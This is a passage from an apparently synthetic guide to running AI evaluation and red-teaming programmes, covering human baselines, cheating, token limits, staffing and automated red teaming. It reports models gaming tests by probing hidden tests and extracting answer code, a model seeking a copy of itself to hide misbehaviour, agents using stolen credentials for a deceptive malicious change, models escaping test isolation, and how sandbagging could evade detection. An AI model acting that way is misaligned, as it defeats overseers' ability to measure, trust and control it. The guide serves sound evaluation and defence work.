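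A pilot on a model is cheap, so the team should run one before it pays for the timed human attempts. METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs each task in a separate, larger set six times. These roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspicious runs.

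The team also has to keep the tasks out of future training data. METR has publicly released only 11 of HCAST's 78 task families. A team that wants to show readers what its tasks are like can likewise publish a few examples that it no longer uses for scoring. When METR tests an open-source model through a hosting company, it looks for a company that won't retain any of the data.

METR's evidence suggests that models cannot yet take over much of the design work. In November 2026, METR reported that it had asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

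### What human baselines cost

Human baselines can easily become the largest item in the budget. If the team builds 50 tasks of 16 hours each and times three people on every task, the baselines take 2,400 hours of work and cost $240,000 at $100 an hour.

This assumes that every attempt succeeds. Only 51% of METR's attempts on the HCAST and eight-hour research tasks succeeded. At that rate, the team would need almost six attempts to get three successes on each task. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the total rises to about 4,700 hours and $470,000, and ten people working full time would need about 12 weeks. Even these estimates may be too low, because METR's success rate includes many tasks much shorter than 16 hours.

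Three successful attempts give only a rough estimate of how long a task takes. METR averages the times of successful attempts with the geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If three people take 8, 16 and 32 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 8 × 16 × 32, or 16 hours. But if the slowest person gives up, that attempt is left out and the mean falls to about 11 hours, which makes the task look easier.

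ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried to measure how much such problems matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time. On this evidence, a few baselines per task are enough to track how fast models improve, but they give only weak support for a claim that a model has passed a fixed threshold, such as a time horizon of 16 hours.

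Who is timed also matters. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. A "two-hour task" in METR's suite is therefore closer to two hours for a new hire than for an experienced employee. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of testers leave the results with almost no meaning. This is a serious objection to using the time horizons to predict which jobs AI could take over, but it is too strong when comparing models on the same tasks, because errors in the human times affect all the models in much the same way.

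To save money, the team could time people on 15 of the 50 tasks and have experts estimate the length of all 50. That would cost $72,000, not counting failed attempts. If the experts' estimates for the 15 averaged 12 hours and the measured times averaged 18, the team could multiply the other 35 estimates by 1.5. This correction assumes that experts misjudge all the tasks by the same factor, so the 15 should include some of the hardest.

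Some tests need only a minimal human baseline. If a team is testing whether a model can take control of a file server, one successful attempt by a person is enough to prove that the task can be solved. Timed human baselines are worth the expense when the claim compares a model with people.

### A slow test in a laboratory

Testing what people can do with a model's help takes much longer. One worry is that AI could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe what they call the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

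In a randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks, including growing cells and assembling DNA, that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had access to the internet alone. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Nobody taught them the methods. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

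The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes a modest harm, no effect and a large benefit.

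The trial was too small to settle the main question because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If the true rates were 6.6% and 13.2%, a trial would need 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues say that the work was considerably harder for novices than expert opinion and pilot tests had suggested. A larger pilot would have taken a lot of resources, but probably fewer than discovering the problem in the full trial, which used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

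The age of the models limits the result even more. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR put at about 12 hours, compared with 101 minutes for Opus 4. Those figures come from software tasks and cannot be converted into skill at teaching laboratory work, but they show how different the newer models were.

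The trial is therefore not evidence either way on whether a 2026 model would help novices. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image to them, so a more skilled group might have got more help from the same models.

A programme that needs this kind of evidence regularly should keep the protocol, ethical approval and laboratory ready between trials. It can run its quick biology tests on both the models from the last trial and new models. If a new model does much better, the trial's result no longer covers it and the programme should consider another trial. The quick tests cannot replace a trial, because the mid-2025 models did well on biology questions but this did not lead to more finished work.

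### When the model cheats

Even a well-built task can give a misleading score if the model cheats. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. METR reported increasingly clear examples in June 2025. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would score it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

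METR normally counts these runs as failures. For Sol, it also calculated the results with the runs excluded and with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; the estimate is far beyond the suite's reliable range |

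None of these figures is a sound measure of Sol's ability. Counting a run as a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

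The problem seems to have been smaller with GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. Its time horizon was about 13 hours if cheating counted as success and 5.7 hours if it counted as failure, according to Smith in a news item labelled as AI-generated. The item wrongly describes a time horizon as how long a model can work unattended, so these figures are less trustworthy than METR's own account of Sol. If they are right, the choice of how to count cheating changed the estimate by a factor of about two for GPT-5.4 and more than 20 for Sol.

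A team should budget time for people to read transcripts. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. If a 50-task suite produces 300 runs and the software flags 60, two reviewers who each spend 45 minutes on every flagged run will need 90 hours in total. Reviewers should also read some successful runs that weren't flagged, because the software will miss new exploits. When they find a loophole, the task designer has to close it and the team has to repeat the affected runs, including those of earlier models if it wants to compare them.

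Reviewers should record what the model did as well as whether it broke the rules. In a test of hacking ability, a model that breaks into the scoring server has failed the assigned task but may have shown the skill the team was worried about.

### Other reasons for a misleading score

Refusals can distort a score, as they did in OpenAI's biology tests of Astra. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, its success rate is 40% when refusals count as failures and 70% when they count as successes. Its success rate on the tasks it attempted is 57%, but this is a fair estimate only if the refused tasks were no harder than the others. The best remedy is to test a helpful-only version of the model, as OpenAI did. The biology trial partly avoided the problem by using models with their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off.

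Leaked answers make a model look stronger than it is. The model may have seen them in training, or it may find them on the web during the test. To look for leaks, the team can write new tasks and compare the model's results on the new and old ones, as OpenAI did when it suspected that Astra had trained on some of the flaws in ExploitBench. Testing an older model that cannot have seen either set helps show whether the two sets are equally hard. Suppose the older model solves about half of each set, while the new model solves 90% of the old tasks and 60% of the new ones. The two sets are about equally hard, so the new model has probably seen some of the old answers.

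Broken tasks are common even in a carefully built suite. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. These 68 tasks were 40% of the original 170, although 13 of the changes affected only the human completion time. Broken tasks distort results most when models are very good. If five tasks out of 50 have no solution, a perfect model scores 90%, and a team that does not read the failed runs may conclude that the model still has weaknesses.

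Reading failed runs can also show whether a model gave up. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model had abandoned the task too early in 16 of them. A harness that prompts the model to continue might turn some of these failures into successes.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest problem to rule out. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might fail on purpose, for example because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Scores far below chance can reveal this. On 60 four-option questions, a model guessing at random would get about 15 right, and would get five or fewer only about once in 1,000 attempts. A score that low would mean that either the answer key was wrong or the model knew enough to avoid the correct answers. A more careful model could avoid detection by scoring at chance level.

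Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, look for a sudden drop in scores between checkpoints, or train the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. None of these checks is conclusive. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported an incident in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried if a later model appeared much better behaved, because that model might have learned to evade detection, and an ordinary pre-release test could not show whether it had.

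### When a score is only a lower bound

A model can also fail because the test stopped it too soon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that allowing ten times as many tokens increased the number of attack steps models completed by up to 59%, which would take a model from 10 steps to about 16. In another set of hacking tasks, AISI found that models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and some of these took 50 million. A team with a limit of 5 million would have recorded all of these as failures.

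More tokens do not help on every task. The Decoder reports that AISI found the largest benefits where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of medical questions, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every release period it examined. But a test may reach its token limit before performance plateaus. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

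A team can check whether the token budget is limiting a model's score by recording how many tokens each success took. One set of long runs then shows roughly what the score would have been at any smaller budget. Suppose a model has solved 52% of tasks by 3 million tokens, 61% by 10 million and 67% by 30 million. The score is still rising, so the team should report "at least 67%". If the figures were 66%, 67% and 67%, the team could report about 67% for that harness, although a better harness might still raise the score.

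A lower bound can be enough for a decision. If the developer has promised extra protections at 60%, a result of "at least 67%" means they are required. If the threshold is 80%, the same result does not show that the model is below it, so the team has to test further or treat the question as open.

Evaluators sometimes set a low token limit deliberately. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons for hacking, because without the limit models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable but understates what they can do.

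A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part meant to measure the skill in question. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the office network that leads to the equipment. AISI therefore cautioned that the result does not necessarily show that the model is weak at attacking industrial systems. Measuring that skill would require a second test that starts inside the industrial network.

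### When to drop a test

A test loses most of its value when the best models pass nearly all of it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that to locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

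Models tend to solve a given task either nearly every time or almost never, so running the five longest tasks repeatedly adds little information. A model that could solve only half of all such tasks would still solve at least four of the five about 19% of the time. With so few tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

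Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite looks exhausted only because METR measures at 50% success, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, since the horizon at that level is several times shorter and falls where the suite has more tasks. This would be a good reason to keep the suite for claims about reliable work. His argument is weaker for very high reliability, where METR would need many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. It also has little relevance to misuse, because an attacker who can make several attempts may need only one success.

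Replacing a test takes so long that work has to start well before the old one fails. METR released its enlarged suite in late January 2026 and already called it "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February (METR, 2026). The next major update came in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which METR's own staff had to score.

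Suppose time horizons double every four months, a new suite takes six months to build, and the team wants to use it for a year. Over those 18 months, horizons would grow about 23-fold. If the best model starts with a horizon of 16 hours, the suite needs tasks of around 360 hours, or nine working weeks. Timing three people on one such task would cost about $108,000. At that price, most programmes would have to rely on estimated times, use fewer tasks or find another way to measure the models.

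A team should retire a test if models have saturated it, if the answers have leaked, if models keep finding loopholes faster than the designer can close them, or if the ability it measures no longer bears on any decision. A saturated test can no longer support the claim that a leading model lacks a dangerous ability. It can still be useful for screening small or older models, because a model that fails easy tasks even with good elicitation is unlikely to manage much harder ones.

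Before a team replaces a test, it should run several models on both the old and new versions. METR did this in January for 14 models. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR attributes such differences mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance.

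## Staffing the programme

An evaluation programme needs people to write and repair tasks, run the models, keep the test environment secure, read transcripts, and explain the results to whoever decides on the release. In a small team one person may do several of these jobs, but each needs someone with time set aside for it.

### The jobs

| Role | Work in an ordinary week | Busiest when |
|---|---|---|
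| Subject expert, such as a virologist or professional hacker | Checks threat models and answer keys, tries out draft tasks, and judges whether a model's answer would really help an attacker | A result is close to a threshold |
| Task writer | Writes new tasks, repairs faulty ones and tests the scoring programs | Models start to pass most of a suite |
| Elicitation engineer | Tries changes to the prompts, tools and harness on practice tasks, and records which ones raise the score | A new model arrives |
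| Infrastructure and security engineer | Keeps the test environments running, controls access and checks that models cannot get out | Large runs start |
| Statistician | Works out how many runs a claim needs and how uncertain the results are | The team is planning the runs or writing the report |
| Transcript reviewer | Reads suspicious runs and a sample of the others, looking for cheating, refusals and faults | Runs have just finished |
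| Programme manager | Updates the schedule, arranges access to models, and decides who fixes what | Two releases overlap |
| Release lead | Turns the results into a recommendation, presents it to the decision-makers, and records what they decided and why | A release is days away |

METR combines many of these jobs in one role, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. According to the job notice, the recruit will run models on tasks, check the results, draw graphs, write up conclusions for system cards and regulators, and keep several evaluations on track at once. METR wants someone who works fast and also reads transcripts closely enough to spot bugs. Those demands conflict near a deadline, so a colleague should check a sample of the transcripts.

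Infrastructure is harder to combine with other work. METR (2026) sought an engineer with at least eight years' experience to manage its cloud systems, which run many thousands of containers (isolated software environments) at once. The engineer also adjusts network restrictions and controls which staff can reach which systems. Mistakes in this job can harm outsiders. Mandiner's *Újabb AI-modell szabadult el az interneten* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during hacking tests, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner left them with internet access. When two organisations share a test, a named engineer on each side should confirm the isolation settings with the other before the first run.

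Even a small team should assign some jobs to different people. An engineer who has spent weeks improving a harness wants it to work, so somebody else should review the runs. The release lead should not report to a manager if a bad result would delay that manager's launch.

### Team sizes and pay

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Its budget is £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole institute at roughly 100 employees, which is probably too low if AISI's figure is right. The staff cover subjects from hacking to political persuasion, so only a fraction of them work on any one test. When a reporter visited in May 2026, four people were attacking a single chatbot.

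METR is much smaller. In November 2026 METR named 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting its leadership and policy staff.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the most dangerous abilities of the company's models, had 11 people in December 2024, according to Schechner of the Wall Street Journal. By September 2025 it had about 15, according to 1440, a news digest citing Fortune. In March 2026 Anthropic combined the team with two others to form the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. The three teams together had about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the team concentrates on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, so its headcount does not include everyone at the company who tests models.

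The size of a campaign is also a poor guide to how many people a company employs to test models year-round. For instance, the dozens of experts who tested GPT-4 came from outside OpenAI.

These organisations compete for the same people but offer very different pay. AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to the New York Times. METR offered between $286,000 and $503,000 for the evaluation job described above, and Anthropic advertised $320,000 to $850,000 for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*. AISI still recruits from AI companies, partly because some people see the job as a "tour of duty" in government. These people eventually leave, so a programme that depends on them should have written procedures and at least two people who can run each test.

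### Reporting lines

A worrying result is useful only if it reaches someone who can delay the release. In February 2025, five members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team learned that, according to a controlled trial, a forthcoming Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours on the data but still could not tell whether the model was safe, so Anthropic held it back for ten days, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site retelling an investigation by TIME.

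Anthropic's job notice places the Frontier Red Team in the company's Policy organisation. Anthropic announced that a reorganisation in March 2026 moved the team into the institute led by Jack Clark, a co-founder who also became Head of Public Benefit. Both arrangements keep the team outside the product groups, and a co-founder should be able to take its results straight to the company's leadership.

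Fortune (2025) reported that the team has to publicise its findings widely as well as evaluate models, a combination it described as unique among AI companies. Publicity helps other companies and governments prepare, but it also encourages the team to favour striking demonstrations over the dull checks that a release decision may depend on. A team inside a product group would instead be under pressure to finish on time and find nothing serious.

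OpenAI puts a committee, its Safety Advisory Group, between its testers and its leadership. Committee members can challenge weak evidence before it affects a decision, but they may play down disagreement among the testers. To prevent this, the release lead should write down the testers' recommendation, including any dissent, before the committee meets, and the final decision-makers should receive that document unedited.

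### Sizing the team for its busiest month

Suppose a developer releases eight models a year and testing each one takes 60 person-days, for a total of 480. If each employee has 200 working days a year after holidays, illness and training, the developer needs 2.4 testers on average. But if two releases fall in the same month of 20 working days, the developer needs six testers to finish the 120 person-days of work that month. A team of three would need 40 working days, so the developer would have to delay a release by about a month or skip some tests.

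Such clashes happen in most years. If each of the eight releases were equally likely to fall in any month, the busiest month of the year would look like this:

| Releases in the busiest month | People needed | Share of years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 6 | 68% |
| 3 or more | 9 or more | 27% |

A developer can spread its evaluation work more evenly than chance would by spacing out its own releases. An outside evaluator that tests models from several companies has less control over timing. METR lists 11 evaluations and reviews for 2025, six of them published between 31 January and 16 April, including three in the three weeks from 12 February. Publication dates only roughly indicate when the staff did the work, but a team sized for one report a month would probably have struggled during that period.

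Six people provide 1,200 days of work a year, and release testing uses 480 of them. The team can spend the other 720 writing new tests, repairing old ones and studying past results. Most of this work can wait a few weeks when releases overlap. The plan fails if managers give those 720 days to another project with fixed deadlines.

A team with enough days in total can also be short of one skill. If 15 of the 60 days require a biologist, two releases in a month require 30 days of biology. A team of six with one biologist would be ten days short of biology, even if the other five members were free. The programme manager should repeat the calculation for each role.

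Hiring is too slow to cover a sudden peak in work. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. Extra people for a busy month have to come from a list of colleagues and contractors who have already practised on the tests. Three releases at once may exhaust even that list, so the company's leaders should agree in advance which release would wait.

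### Where testers sit and who employs them

A central team needs fewer people than separate teams in each product group. Suppose the eight releases come from four groups, with two releases each. If each group has its own testers, it needs three people to test a release within a month, or 12 across the four groups. A central team of six could do the same work unless three releases coincided. It would also have enough work for a full-time statistician, which a team of three would not, and it could compare models from different groups on the same tests.

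Testers inside a product group learn sooner when a feature changes, and they know how customers use it. But they may be less independent, because they work alongside the people whose launch they may have to delay. A large developer can get most of both the product knowledge and the independence if a central team owns the tests and the final report, and one person in each product group runs routine checks and tells that team about changes. A developer with one main line of models has little reason to spread its testers across product groups.

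The developer must also decide how closely testers work with the engineers who build safeguards. The Frontier Red Team's job notice mentions both cooperation with the company's safeguards staff and exercises in which AI defenders compete with AI attackers. AISI's red team works outside the companies but sends them its findings, and the companies try to fix the weaknesses and report back.

Close contact between testers and engineers makes repairs faster, but it makes the final test less informative. A safeguard may block all 40 attacks that testers showed the engineers and still fail against a new one. Some testers should therefore work with the engineers during development, while others stay out of the design meetings and bring new attacks to the last test before release.

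Employees are the best choice for secret material and for work that depends on knowing why earlier tests failed. Contractors suit work that comes in bursts, such as timing people on a new set of tasks. Members of the public offer numbers and variety. Anthropic described red teaming with crowdworkers, people paid online for small jobs, before its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) turned to national security. In *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* (Groll, 2023), Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy official, said a company can't "red team at scale" internally. Anthropic already had a large evaluation team, but Sellitto believed it still needed people from many backgrounds.

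A large group of outside testers can still find few flaws. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay anyone who finds a serious flaw. In one, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking a filter for dangerous biology. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions and weaker ones for another three, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. The 430 hours amount to about 54 eight-hour days, nearly as much as the example above allows for a whole release. Anthropic did not have to employ anyone for those days, but its staff still had to read the submissions and judge their severity.

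### The strain of harmful material

Red teamers deliberately produce material that most people try to avoid. The New York Times watched four people at AISI try to get a chatbot to explain how to produce anthrax, and they eventually succeeded. Other testers try to elicit content that involves sexual abuse or encourages self-harm.

These subjects cause different kinds of strain. Detailed descriptions of abuse can distress testers, especially those who read hundreds of them, as social media moderators also find. Instructions for a weapon may be dull to read, but the tester has to keep them secret and may worry about what would happen if they leaked. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so its staff can't discuss some of their work with friends or family. Short deadlines add to the pressure, as they did for the five Anthropic staff in the hotel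 room.

METR promised a "generous mental health allowance" in a posting it created in 2023, and its current benefits include wellness support and a budget for coaching managers. METR offers these benefits to all staff and mostly studies what AI agents can do on computers, so the benefits are not evidence that its testers have suffered harm or that the support prevents it. An allowance also relies on the tester to notice a problem and ask for help.

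A manager can reduce the strain more directly by changing the work. Suppose a campaign produces 1,200 disturbing transcripts and each takes five minutes to review. One reviewer would need 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. Five reviewers limited to two hours a day would finish in ten working days and spend most of their time on other tasks. Software that groups near-identical transcripts could further reduce how much each person reads. Sharing the work exposes more people to the material, so it makes more sense when the harm comes from repetition than when a single image could be traumatic.

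Testers should know what they will see before they agree to the work. They should be able to refuse a subject without giving a reason or losing pay, because the people with the strongest reasons may be the least willing to explain them. Contractors need the same access to counselling as employees, including for some time after the contract ends. The manager should track how many people ask to move to other work, since testers who fear looking weak may not report distress in a survey.

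### AI agents as staff

AI agents can take over some of this reading, and they now do some of the attacking too. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounties combined. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September.

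Results for Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic announced in November, support the same conclusion. 智东西 reports that Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers had in 23 of 24 biology tests, and matched them in the other. In a different test, Anvil found a substantial leak of a model's hidden reasoning after 435 requests, while a human expert needed about 102,200. Anthropic made these comparisons itself, on its own safeguards, so they are weaker evidence than an outside trial. If they are roughly right, though, Sellitto's point about scale no longer holds for this kind of attack.

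Automating attacks creates more work for the staff who evaluate the results. If a system reports 50 jailbreaks overnight, and a specialist needs two hours to reproduce each one and judge how dangerous the answer is, the specialist has two and a half weeks of work. A programme that adopts such a system may need fewer people to write hostile prompts and more people to evaluate the answers. It still needs task writers, because models are not yet good at designing evaluations.

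Some reviews are too large for people to do alone. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own past cybersecurity tests and published its findings nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Mandiner reports that the review covered more than 140,000 cases. At ten minutes each, reading them would take over 23,000 hours, so finishing in nine days would require more than 300 people working full time.

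Outside evaluators face the same difficulty with fewer staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the six METR researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the company's documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, is the most detailed account of what happens when a small team has AI agents do its reading. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August, to resolve questions about the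 data and fill gaps in it. Over the six days, they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and worked through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, someone reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 65,000 hours, or about 40 years of work, to read them all. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often directed others. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis and used about $400,000 worth of computing, roughly what METR pays an evaluation engineer in a year.

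The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that reviewed this transcript did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another reviewing agent to check, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because other agents in the attack had approved the change. A second opinion from the same model is therefore poor protection against a shared bias.

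The investigators also had to consider whether the reviewing agents were honest. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running Sol, so the model was helping to investigate its own conduct. They noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

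Mother Jones cites these problems as a reason to consider the study incomplete. METR agrees that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but it thinks the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. The investigation's account of who sent messages and when deserves more trust than its account of motives. To check how much of the message traffic their transcripts covered, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They also tested their reconstructed timeline against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. A summary of why an agent joined the attack is much harder to check.

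Reviewing agents should give a quotation and its location for every finding, so that a person can verify the finding in minutes. If a person checks 60 findings chosen at random and all are correct, the true error rate is probably below 5%. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and compare their interpretation with the transcript.

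That check cannot show what the agents missed. To estimate how much they missed, the team can hide known examples of cheating among the transcripts. If the agents find 16 of 20, they are probably missing about a fifth of similar cases in the real data, and a larger share of subtle ones. The team should also have another developer's model repeat part of the review, if security rules allow it. People should themselves read any transcript that could change a release decision.

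## Running a red-team campaign

Attacking the system may take up less than half the work of a red-team campaign. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, estimates the cost of a fictional campaign for a social media company that wants to know whether its new chatbot would produce content about eating disorders. Out of 143 person-days, the team spends 43 on recruiting testers, setting the scope and writing scenarios, 55 on the attacks, and 45 on analysing and reporting the results. Ofcom left out the cost of computing and of fixing any problems the team finds.

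### Goals, people and model versions

A campaign starts with the questions the developer cannot yet answer about its system. Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's procedure for outside red teamers, in which each area of testing ideally comes with questions about what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause the harm. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas because they have seen the early test results. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list.

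Suppose a developer is about to release an assistant that reads a company's email and pays its invoices. Discovering problems that nobody has thought of requires varied testers with a lot of freedom, while testing whether the payment safeguards hold requires skilled attackers and a nearly finished product. If one campaign has to do both, the developer should set aside people and time for each, or the testers may spend all their hours on the safeguards.

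The goal also determines whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, while misinformation and bias in images mattered more for DALL-E 3. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends including ordinary users who did not help build the product, because they may notice harms that security specialists would overlook. For the invoice assistant, the developer would want some accountants, who know what kinds of problems occur in real invoices.

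The developer then decides which version of the system the testers will see. Ahmad and colleagues compare four possibilities.

| Version | What it is good for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Learning what the model can do in time to influence its later training | Harder to use, and may not show the model's full ability |
| Model with some safeguards, such as trained refusals | Testing the refusals and planning further protections | Behaves differently from the product that customers will get |
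| Model with its filters and other protections, before release | Finding gaps while there is still time to close them | May lack the monitoring and account bans that the product will have |
| Released product | Testing all the protections together | Users already have access |

If testers spend a month attacking an early version of the model and the developer then retrains it, many of their findings may no longer apply. For the payment safeguards, the developer should therefore wait to test until the model has its filters in place, even though this leaves less time for repairs.

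### Dividing the work between people and programs

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from Microsoft's red teaming of more than 100 generative AI products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, applications and features made up 45% of these products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants) 15%. Because the lessons come mostly from systems built around models, they may be less useful for testing whether a raw model could help someone design a pathogen.

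Microsoft's red team starts with the harm that an attacker could cause through a particular product, then works back to the attacks that might cause it. When there were too many products to test by hand, the team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that automates part of the work. It generates variations on an attack, sends them to the system and gives the responses a first score. People decide which risks matter and judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine. They also judge what is harmful in a particular language or culture, and how a reply might affect a user in distress.

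Automation makes the largest difference to the number of attacks. Ofcom reports that Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. In Ofcom's fictional campaign, people write the first prompts and a language model turns them into 10,000 prompts within days.

Someone still has to judge the responses, and at three minutes each, 10,000 responses would take 500 hours to read. One interviewee told Ofcom that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing, so the campaign would need 25 reviewers if each stopped at that point. Alternatively, a classifier could screen the responses first. If 50 responses are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag 244 responses, of which 45 are harmful. One person could read the flagged responses in about 12 hours.

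The team would never see the other five harmful responses. Even if it read 300 unflagged responses at random, it would have only about a one in seven chance of finding any of them. So the team should first test the classifier on examples that people have already judged, including subtle ones. Classifiers can also flag harmless content. One developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had mistaken belly buttons for sexual content.

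### How instructions change the findings

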